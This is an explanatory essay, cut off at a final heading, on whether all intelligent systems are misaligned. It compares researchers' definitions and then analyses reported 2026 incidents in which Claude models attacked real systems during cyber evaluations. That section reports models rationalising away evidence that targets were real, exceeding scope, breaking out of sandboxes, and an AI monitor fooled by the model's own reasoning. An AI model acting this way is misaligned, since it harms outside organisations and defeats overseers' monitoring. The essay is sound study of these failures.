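# Is every intelligent system misaligned? Separating divergent goals from error, side effects and drift

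## What the claim of universal misalignment says

In research on artificial intelligence, *alignment* means getting an AI system to act in accordance with what people intend or value, and a *misaligned* system is one that does not. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Writers now also describe companies, governments, marriages and organisms in these terms. Some of them make the *universal misalignment claim*, which holds that all intelligent systems are misaligned, whether or not anybody designed them. The claim ranges from a weak form that could hardly be false to much stronger ones, depending largely on what its defenders mean by "misaligned".

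### The claim in use

The LessWrong discussion *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?* contains a blunt statement of the claim. The person who started it wanted the field to study the alignment of systems in general, because a human or a government with godlike powers might be as dangerous as a machine with them. One commenter agreed, writing, "The misalignment problem is universal". The commenter argued that politicians, laws and credit-score systems are all misaligned to some degree with the goals of the people who created them or gave them power. The same goes for any ordinary person, who differs slightly from the rest of humanity and whom a stranger would not want to see with near-infinite power. On this argument, enough power turns even a tiny misalignment into an enormous risk.

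Others make much the same claim without mentioning power. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes misalignment as "a structural property of any high-dimensional system operating under shifting constraints", with drift as the default. The essay *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers* compares corporations, organisms and misaligned AI. Each depends on a core imperative, whether profit, food or electricity, and pursuing it can conflict with human values. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* extends the idea to spouses and allied nations, who never solve alignment and at best keep renegotiating it.

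In 2025, the commenter godelski wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the alignment problem "has always been about the gap between intended outcomes and actual outcomes". This definition makes the universal claim easiest to defend. The thread was about a blog post, *Problems in AI alignment* (2025), which asked why there is no "pharmaceutical alignment" or "school curriculum alignment", given that people want to steer medicines and curricula toward their goals too. In the same comment, godelski cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted from it once they optimise for it.

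An *aim-outcome gap* is any difference between what someone aimed at and what happened, whatever caused it. If misalignment means only this, the universal claim needs almost no argument, because nothing that acts gets exactly what it aims at every time. A farmer who loses a crop to a frost that no one forecast is misaligned on this definition, and so is a chess champion who loses a game.

Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention before the results are known, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design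 behind modern language models, in the year 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging by consequences alone would have to relabel the system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Courts judge negligence by what a person could have known when they acted, and Großmann wants the same rule for alignment. The absence of harm doesn't show that a system is aligned either, because a misaligned system may happen to cause none.

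The objection carries some extra weight because Großmann has no obvious motive to call fewer systems misaligned. Großmann is a severe critic of alignment and argues in the same paper that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions.

### Aligned with whom

Some writers say nearly the opposite of the universal claim. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher originally wrote for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned". The newsletter essay *Aligned to Whom* goes further and calls people "superb at alignment". It says that people have for centuries made their systems serve chosen beneficiaries, with ruthless success, and that the question worth asking is who benefited.

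This seems to contradict the LessWrong reply, but the two claims may concern different aims. To call a system misaligned is to compare it with some aim, its *reference aim*. That aim may be the system's own, its designer's, its employer's, or one that an observer ascribes to a process without intentions, such as natural selection. Calling a system misaligned without naming the reference aim is incomplete, just as "to the left" is incomplete without saying of what.

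Suppose a social media company uses recommendation software to hold users' attention, which it sells to advertisers. The software brings in the revenue that shareholders want, so the company is aligned with its owners. The public wants accurate news, among other things. If false stories hold attention better than true ones and the software therefore spreads them, the company is also misaligned with the public. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) uses this point to challenge the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media AI is already misaligned with humanity, because the claim leaves open which people the AI is misaligned with and on what. A system might be aligned with an adversary of its owners.

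*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses a less hypothetical case from the AI industry. It takes up Karen Hao's argument in *Empire of AI* that AI companies reach their goals by systematically exploiting smaller parties, particularly in the Global South. One example is OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers to label and clean "toxic" data. If Hao is right, the companies did not fail at what they were attempting. Their conduct would show a large gap if the reference aim were the workers' interests, but none if it were the companies' own goals.

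*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) builds this relativity into the theory. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not serve the principal's interests. In LaCroix's account, an AI system's principals include both its "shareholders", the developers, companies and users on whose behalf it acts, and its "stakeholders", the people it affects. A system can perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, yet remain misaligned because it serves one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, instead of whether it is aligned.

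One version of the universal claim is trivially true. People want incompatible things, so a critic who can choose the reference aim after inspecting a system will always find someone it is misaligned with. This follows more from the variety of human wants than from anything about intelligent systems.

### What researchers mean by the word

Usage within the field is not much more consistent. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six separate problems called "the alignment problem", from preventing a takeover by AI agents to ensuring good long-term outcomes for society. Some researchers chose a broad meaning deliberately. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats misalignment as the general description of many problems with other names, including racial and gender bias in hiring algorithms and the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off.

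The best-known narrow definition is Paul Christiano's, from the same year. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help, and who is still aligned after misunderstanding an instruction, overlooking a harmful side effect, or not knowing that H would mind it. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H prefers oranges. Buying apples is not what H wants, but A is buying them because it is trying to do *whatever H wants*, and for Christiano that is enough. Learning that H prefers oranges would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

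This definition is deliberately narrow. It does not cover the problem of working out what is right, and a well-meaning system with bad information could do terrible damage while remaining aligned. It also concerns what an operator wants, so the public's interests count only if the operator cares about them. Christiano concedes that the central terms are vague. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and it seems wrong to equate a system's motives with whatever its training optimised. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be a mistake to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it. Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano used the more specific label "intent alignment" for essentially the same idea.

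Christiano also seems to have written another reply in the LessWrong discussion. The writer claims to be a nice person whom the world should be unusually happy to empower, but doubts being aligned, in the strong sense people want from AI, with anyone except perhaps "Paul Christiano". The writer adds that humanity is not even the right kind of thing to be aligned with. By this strict standard, perhaps every person is misaligned with every other. But someone can be misaligned in this sense and still be very decent, which suggests that calling someone misaligned, without saying more, is not much of an accusation.

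Technical work on machine learning locates the gap elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) places it between two objectives. "Outer" alignment concerns the difference between what the programmers want and the objective they train the system on. "Inner" alignment concerns the difference between that training objective and the one the trained system comes to pursue. Bad behaviour is then a consequence of the gap, whereas under the definition from Hacker News it would be the gap itself.

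Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises because of problems with the system's objectives. The system acts competently, and the problem is what it does. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is, in Carlsmith's terms, passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the cleanup. An agent with bad objectives may actively work against the people who want to stop it, and Carlsmith wants a term for that danger alone. The definition therefore excludes accidents with other causes. It also excludes harm that the designers intended, such as a weapon killing the people its makers meant it to kill. Carlsmith classes corporations and nations as human agents and concentrates on artificial ones, so anyone who applies the definition to firms is extending it.

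The researchers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define a misaligned system more briefly, as one whose goals are undesirable to humans. This definition leaves out the designer's intention, so a machine that faithfully pursues its maker's cruel goal can be misaligned, which Carlsmith's wording does not obviously allow. But humans disagree about what is undesirable, and the definition does not specify whose objections count.

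These three definitions differ in some details but share the idea of *goal misalignment*, a gap that arises because the system pursues something other than the reference aim or gives the wrong weight to parts of that aim. LaCroix's account is wider. For LaCroix, unequal information between principal and agent is enough to produce an alignment problem even when the agent's objective is perfect, so the account includes failures that Christiano would attribute to ignorance.

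Google DeepMind's scheme draws the boundary by asking what would prevent the harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and group them into four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker enlists it to attack critical infrastructure.
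- Misalignment: the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

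Testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on human mistakes, but a system that acts against its developer calls for the defences used against an untrustworthy insider.

Shah and colleagues warn that the areas can overlap and do not cover every case. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a businessman called Bob knowingly relies on AI strategists that will, centuries later, put all the resources in the universe into thriving 21st-century businesses. This sounds like misalignment because the machines' own values win, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob chose the outcome knowingly.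 Everyone else may have left the choice to him by accident.

The other caveat is that Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in what they call a very expansive sense. It covers "instinctive" biases that a model has learned, as well as cases where training taught the model to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Some false beliefs therefore count as misalignment on this scheme, so the line between misalignment and mistakes is less sharp than it looks from the four headings. They also defer goal drift to future work, so the scheme does not cover change over time.

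### Five ways to lose a box of vaccines

For example, a health office hires a courier to bring a box of vaccines to a village by noon. The reference aim is the office's aim of getting usable vaccines to the village on time, with no needless damage on the way. If the vaccines arrive spoiled or never arrive, there is an aim-outcome gap, but the outcome alone doesn't show what caused it.

Perhaps the courier thought the mountain road was open, but a landslide had closed it, and the ice melted during the detour. This is a *false belief*. The system has the right goal but is wrong about the facts or about what the office wants. Perhaps instead the courier knew the right road and meant to take it, but took a wrong turn at a junction. That is an *execution error*, a failure to carry out a plan based on the right goal and true beliefs.

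The courier could also deliver the vaccines cold and on time but wreck a wooden bridge on the way by driving an overloaded van across it. The wrecked bridge is a *side effect*, a result that was neither the courier's goal nor a means to it, whether or not the courier foresaw the damage.

In another version, the courier starts the job caring about the vaccines but over some months comes to care only about speed. The courier now leaves the heavy cool box at the depot and reaches the village at eleven with a spoiled load. This is *drift*, a change over time in what a system pursues, measured from a stated starting point (here, the courier's first day). In yet another version, the courier has been selling the vaccines in the next town all along. This is a *divergent goal*, a stable goal that the system pursues competently and that differs from the reference aim.

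The table gives the verdict on each version under four tests of misalignment: the Hacker News definition, Christiano's, Carlsmith's and DeepMind's, in that order.

| What happened | Did the outcome miss the aim? | Had the courier stopped trying to do what the office wants? | Was there a fault in the courier's objectives? | Did the courier knowingly cause harm against the office's intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
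| Thought a closed road was open | Yes | No | No | No |
| Took a wrong turn | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wrecked a bridge | Yes, if the aim covers bridges | Depends on what the courier knew | Depends on the weight the courier gave to bridges | Only if the courier foresaw it |
| Came to care only about speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the courier knew the load would spoil |
| Was selling the vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

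DeepMind's broad sense of "knowingly" complicates the first row. Suppose that training had made the courier sincerely believe the vaccines were poison, and the courier threw them in a river. DeepMind's scheme would class this as misalignment, even though the failure stems from a false belief, as with the closed road. Under Christiano's definition, the courier was still trying to do what the office wants if the reason for destroying the box was that the office would surely want poison destroyed, but not if the courier did it in defiance of the office.

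The bridge is a difficult case for a different reason. The term "side effect" describes how a result relates to the courier's plan, but explains little about why the courier let it happen. If the courier misjudged the load the timbers could bear, a false belief caused the collapse. If the courier knew the bridge would collapse and did not care, the fault is in the goal.

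## False beliefs: the right goal and the wrong facts

A courier delivering vaccines may drive up a closed road because she thinks it is open, even if she cares about the vaccines as much as anyone. People act on both their goals and their beliefs, so a false belief alone can lead someone with a good goal to a bad result.

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, combines an agent's beliefs and its goal in one expression. P(s), the probability the agent assigns to each possible state of the world s, represents its beliefs. U(a, s), the value it assigns to what would follow from action a in that state, represents its goal. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of P(s) × U(a, s) over all possible states.

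Suppose the courier is carrying 100 doses. Seventy will survive the slow valley road. All 100 will survive the mountain road if it is open, and none will if a landslide has closed it. A courier who thinks the mountain road is 90% likely to be open expects to save 90 doses that way, and takes it. A courier who has heard about the landslide has the same goal but takes the valley road. A third courier, whom a rival has bribed to ruin the delivery, knows about the landslide and takes the mountain road for that reason. The first and third couriers make the same trip and lose all the doses, the first because of a false belief and the third because of a fault in U.

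The first courier may not have been careless, either. If the road is open nine days in ten and nobody had reported the slide, the courier was right to put the chance of an open road at 90%.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong about what is wanted

The courier could also be wrong about what the health office wants, rather than about a fact of the world such as a landslide, and deliver the box to the clinic when the office wanted it at the school. Christiano's assistant makes the same kind of mistake when it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. This kind is harder to classify, because it isn't obvious whether an error about someone's wishes belongs in P or in U.

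Philosophers distinguish two readings of "A is trying to do what H wants." On the *de dicto* reading, A's aim is to do whatever H wants. On the *de re* reading, H wants some particular thing, in this case oranges, and A is trying to bring that thing about. The apple buyer is trying to do what H wants on the first reading but not on the second. An assistant who buys oranges only because the shop pays a commission on them is doing so only on the second, and will keep buying oranges for the commission after H stops wanting them.

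Christiano grants that the other reading is defensible, but he intends the *de dicto* one. On that reading, H's tastes are facts about the world, so a mistake about them is a mistake in P. The assistant has a reason to learn more about them, and has to judge when to ask, based on how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. If it fails to ask when it should have, Christiano counts that as a further error but still considers its motive sound.

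False beliefs are harder to tell apart from wrong goals in machines. In a proposed design called inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do and infers what they want. If it makes bad assumptions about human behaviour, it might conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants cigarettes, and start supplying them. Critics of Christiano's definition have asked whether such a system is mistaken about what the smoker wants or is simply pursuing something else. Supplying the cigarettes is consistent with both. A reasonable way to decide is to check whether the system still treats its conclusion as an estimate and would drop it on better evidence. If so, it has a false belief about what the smoker wants. If nothing the smoker says or does can change the conclusion any more, it has become the system's goal, even though it began as a mistake.

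### When a well-meant error does as much damage

Victims suffer just as much from a sincere mistake as from a hostile plan. Christiano concedes this, but some critics think the concession undermines the case for putting motives first, and they deny that all the urgent problems concern motive. They point out that a very capable system could build an elaborate plan on one false premise, or sincerely try to help people by giving them new powers faster than their judgement could keep up with. It might also persuade them of moral arguments that are wrong.

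Defenders of the narrow definition reply that a well-meaning agent wants to hear about its mistakes and will help correct them. While it is unsure, it also has reason to avoid irreversible steps. A hostile agent has reason to hide what it is doing and resist correction. Greater ability therefore tends to reduce the problem of mistakes but worsen the problem of hostility. Better information is a remedy only for the well-meaning agent, because it makes a hostile one more effective.

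This seems right if the first mistake leaves time for a second try and the agent's beliefs respond to evidence. But if what an agent wants also determines what it is willing to believe, better information may not help much, and the agent may keep making seemingly honest mistakes that all favour the same course of action. In 2026 Anthropic had to work out whether some of its own models had done this.

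### Anthropic's first diagnosis and its withdrawal

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had set each model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, and the models looked for the data there.

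Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise, which involved attacking systems. The company found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI soon gave much the same explanation for one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had exploited a real website in a test that was supposed to be offline.

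There was some support for this, since the prompt was false and security exercises often include realistic details on purpose. But Anthropic's evidence about what the models believed came mainly from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out between actions. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet.

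On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July diagnosis. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now thought that the models' reasoning had leaned towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of an older model.

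### Three explanations and what each predicts

Suppose finishing the exercise is worth B to a model, attacking a real system counts as a harm of size H, and the model assigns a probability p to the target being real. Going ahead makes sense when B is greater than p × H. If H is 100 times B, even a 2% chance that the target is real should be enough to stop the attack.

The attack could still go ahead in three ways. In an *honest error*, p is low because the evidence, as far as the model could tell, supported a low value. In a *belief bent by the task*, p is low because the model's tendency to finish the task biases how it reads the evidence. With *indifference to harm*, H is so small that p hardly affects the decision. The model should respond differently in each case when an experimenter changes the information in front of it.

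| Change | Honest error | Belief bent by the task | Indifference to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same evidence outside the task | Same reading, unless the background matters | Evidence looks real more often | No clear prediction |
| Add signs that the target is real, short of proof | Fewer attacks as doubt grows | Attacks continue while an excuse remains | Attacks continue |
| State outright that the target is real | Attacks stop | Attacks on that target stop, but the model may look for another excuse | Attacks continue |

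### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model put a malicious package into a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its chain of thought generally described these events as a simulation. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay, but it then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. One of its reasons, which Anthropic had already reported in July, was that the systems gave the year as 2026. The model took this as proof that the situation was staged, but the year was in fact 2026.

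Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each output from the incident on its own and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored whether it was real in the remaining 27%.

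The gap is huge, but differences in what the models were told and asked may explain some of it. The original model had read a prompt saying there was no internet access, and the copies had not. Someone told that a building is a film set will reasonably take a policeman there for an actor. Anthropic also asked the copies directly each time, whereas the original model had to raise the matter itself. So the comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but not how unreasonable it was to explain them away.

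The way the model's answers changed during the run is harder to excuse, because evidence that the internet was real was accumulating at the same time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

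The model also changed its stated probabilities for the wrong reasons. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead given that chance, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target. When Anthropic pressed the model in this way after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note no operator would read, and 13% of the time otherwise, an effect Anthropic calls small.

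Next, Anthropic returned to chosen points in the transcript, edited the preceding output to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, and let the model continue. Just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful actions stayed near 45%. If the harmful actions had come from an honest error, that second share should have fallen. "Might be real" could cover a very small probability, and a model that still privately put the chance at 1% would have little reason to change course. In that case, though, its written doubts had almost no connection with whatever was guiding its actions and would be poor evidence of what it believed.

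Mythos 5 apparently gave real harm some weight, though only when the evidence left no room for doubt, so complete indifference doesn't explain its behavior either. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

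Another intervention reminded the model which systems were in scope, without addressing what was real. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that this momentum from the model's own turns also contributed to how it interpreted new evidence.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a description suggested that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

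Overall, Mythos 5's behaviour best fits a belief distorted by the task, combined with considerable indifference. Anthropic identifies both, calling them biased reasoning and recklessness (roughly, giving no weight to harm). A faulty test can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

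### Two models that went wrong differently

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks was about as capable as Mythos 5, at least tested whether the internet it could reach was real. It used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on this after its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It then broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

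It was also biased in reading the evidence, though less than Mythos 5 was. Separate copies judged 66% of what it saw during its investigation to be real, compared with 31% in the original run. But its actions followed its beliefs much more closely. It backed off in every replay where Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none where the opening statement was that the situation was simulated. It admitted at least some bias every time anyone asked.

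The good ending was partly luck, since the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the moment when it had originally recognised the company. When Anthropic told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic replayed the investigation with only unmistakable evidence of reality, the model attacked no real targets but always looked for simulated ones to attack. The false belief seems to have come largely from the model having a task it could not finish and no way to give up.

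Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was on the real internet when it attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote in its reasoning that the company's users were real and, when asked, said 89% of the time that the company was real. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, so its mistake was about what the people in charge wanted, or at least permitted. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner on the system forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

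This looks much more like Christiano's apple buyer, but an inattentive one. Opus 4.7 raised ownership or permission in just 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that nobody had. A belief that the model gives up when first questioned is a weak one, and an assistant that was really trying to do what the operator wanted would probably have asked the same question before deleting a user's account.

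All of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers, so outside confirmation would be useful. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already argued for independent investigations of such incidents, covering the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend.

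METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two of its other reports are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR's report of 5 November is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

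### Does a motivated belief count as an error or as a goal?

People don't ordinarily treat motivated belief as plain ignorance. A landlord who never quite believes reports of a gas leak, because repairs would be expensive, has a false belief, but most tenants would also blame the landlord's reluctance to pay.

There is still a case for classing it as an error. Each model in the four incidents was pursuing only the flag it had been told to find, and each seems to have stopped attacking a target once it had fully given up its false belief about that target. On this view, the remedy is to give models better information and state it more bluntly.

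Correcting a false belief does not remove whatever produced it. When shown proof that the situation was real, Mythos 5 sometimes looked for another simulation, and the internal model always did. The apple buyer does not respond to hearing about the oranges by looking for evidence that oranges are apples. Someone who wants to do whatever H wants has every reason to welcome a correction, so resistance to correction is some evidence about the goal.

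The training that reduced the bias supports the same conclusion. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits. In one kind of exercise, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The exercises taught it something about when to give up, but no new facts about how to recognise the internet, so the change was closer to one in what it gives weight to than in what it believes.

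Such false beliefs could also come from habit, without any motive. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so "this is simulated" has usually been the right answer, and a model might keep giving it where it is wrong. Its errors would then lean in one direction even if it had no wish to believe them. An experimenter could test this by making "simulated" the inconvenient answer, for example by setting a task that counts only if the systems are real. The model should then switch to "real" if its belief was motivated, but not if it was habitual. Habit alone also does not easily explain why Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when someone asked it to justify going ahead.

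If an excessive pull towards finishing the task produced the belief, the system was already weighting the parts of the aim wrongly, and the motivated belief is a case of goal misalignment that works through P. Cases can mix error and misalignment in different proportions, and Opus 4.7 probably belongs nearer to the error end than Mythos 5. DeepMind's broad sense of "knowingly" would also cover a learned bias of this sort. The distinction matters little for some purposes. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, so honest and motivated mistakes both fail its test.

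The difference matters a good deal, though, for catching such behaviour. Anthropic checked the Mythos 5 transcript with an AI monitor it uses to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

Honest mistakes support only the weakest form of the universal claim. Motivated belief supports it better, since both people and machines are prone to it, but systems seem to vary widely in how prone they are. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in that experiment. The still newer Mythos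 5.2 reached outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

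## Execution errors: sound plans that fail in the doing

Better information would not have helped the courier who took a wrong turn, because she already knew the right road.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained this kind of failure with a shopping list in *Intention* (1957). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises the example. A shopper goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down whatever goes into the basket. Suppose both lists include flour but the basket contains sugar instead. The detective should correct the list. The shopper should put the sugar back, because changing "flour" to "sugar" on the list would not fix the mistake. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. The detective's list works like a belief, which should match the world, and the shopper's like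 an intention, which the world should be made to match. Borrowing a remark from Theophrastus, Anscombe described the shopper's mistake as one of performance, not judgement.

The shopper's list can also be wrong. If the household needed rice but the shopper wrote "flour" and bought flour, the shopper followed a bad plan correctly. In an execution error, the shopper has the right list but buys the wrong item.

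### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason classified human error by much the same distinction. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, an error is a *slip* or a *lapse* if the person's actions did not go as planned. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. The error is a *mistake* if the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate, as when a junior doctor gives a kidney patient the usual dose without knowing that such patients need less.

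Slips and lapses are execution errors when the plan was sound. Reason's definition of them, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces, also covers failures in carrying out a bad plan. For example, a courier who is stealing the vaccines can also take a wrong turn, and might end up at the right village by accident. Some mistakes, like the junior doctor's, come from a false belief. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* also counts failures in selecting an objective as mistakes, and some of those would be faults in the goal.

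James Reason does not count bad luck as error. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the example of a pedestrian who fails to cross the street because falling space debris hits him, though he has done nothing wrong. A golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green has made an error but still got the desired result. So whether people achieve their aim does not settle whether they made an error.

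The border between execution errors and false beliefs is less clear. Reason classes some misperceptions as slips, such as a train driver seeing a red signal as green because it is usually green at that point. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people. He normally drove the route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. He probably did not believe, in the ordinary sense, that he was in a single-decker, since he would presumably have given the right answer if anyone had asked him as he set off. He had the knowledge and failed to use it, so it seems reasonable to call this an execution error. A driver whom nobody had told about the low bridge would be a clearer case of false belief.

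### Why every finite agent makes errors

Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, holds that human fallibility can be moderated but never eliminated. One reason to expect the same of any imperfectly reliable agent is that the risk of error grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot correct its errors. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per step, that is about 90% for a hundred steps, 37% for a thousand and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. An agent with a tenth of that error rate has a 37% chance of completing ten thousand steps without an error. For any p below 1, the agent will probably make an error if the task is long enough.

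A check that catches 99 of every 100 slips cuts the rate of uncorrected slips from one per thousand steps to one per hundred thousand. But checks take time and can fail, and some steps are impossible to undo.

Execution can fail because of limited capacity as well as random noise. A three-digit mechanical counter cannot count to 1,000, however reliably its wheels turn. Similarly, any agent with limited memory, time or skill will meet tasks that are too hard for it. Some of the abilities that make an agent skilled can also cause errors. People can carry out familiar routines without thinking about them, which frees their attention for other things, but the routine sometimes runs when they meant to do something else. Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to such *strong habit intrusions*.

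This is a good argument that every finite agent will err at something, but it doesn't show that every agent errs at everything. A pocket calculator may add small numbers for years without a mistake. The argument also doesn't show that anything is wrong with the agent's goal. The probability p measures how reliably the agent does what it is trying to do, so the same calculation applies whether it is trying to deliver vaccines or steal them. The courier's wrong turn counts as an error only because she was trying to take the other road. Errors like hers can therefore support the claim that all finite agents err, but they are not evidence that any agent's goals are misaligned.

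### The hot mess theory

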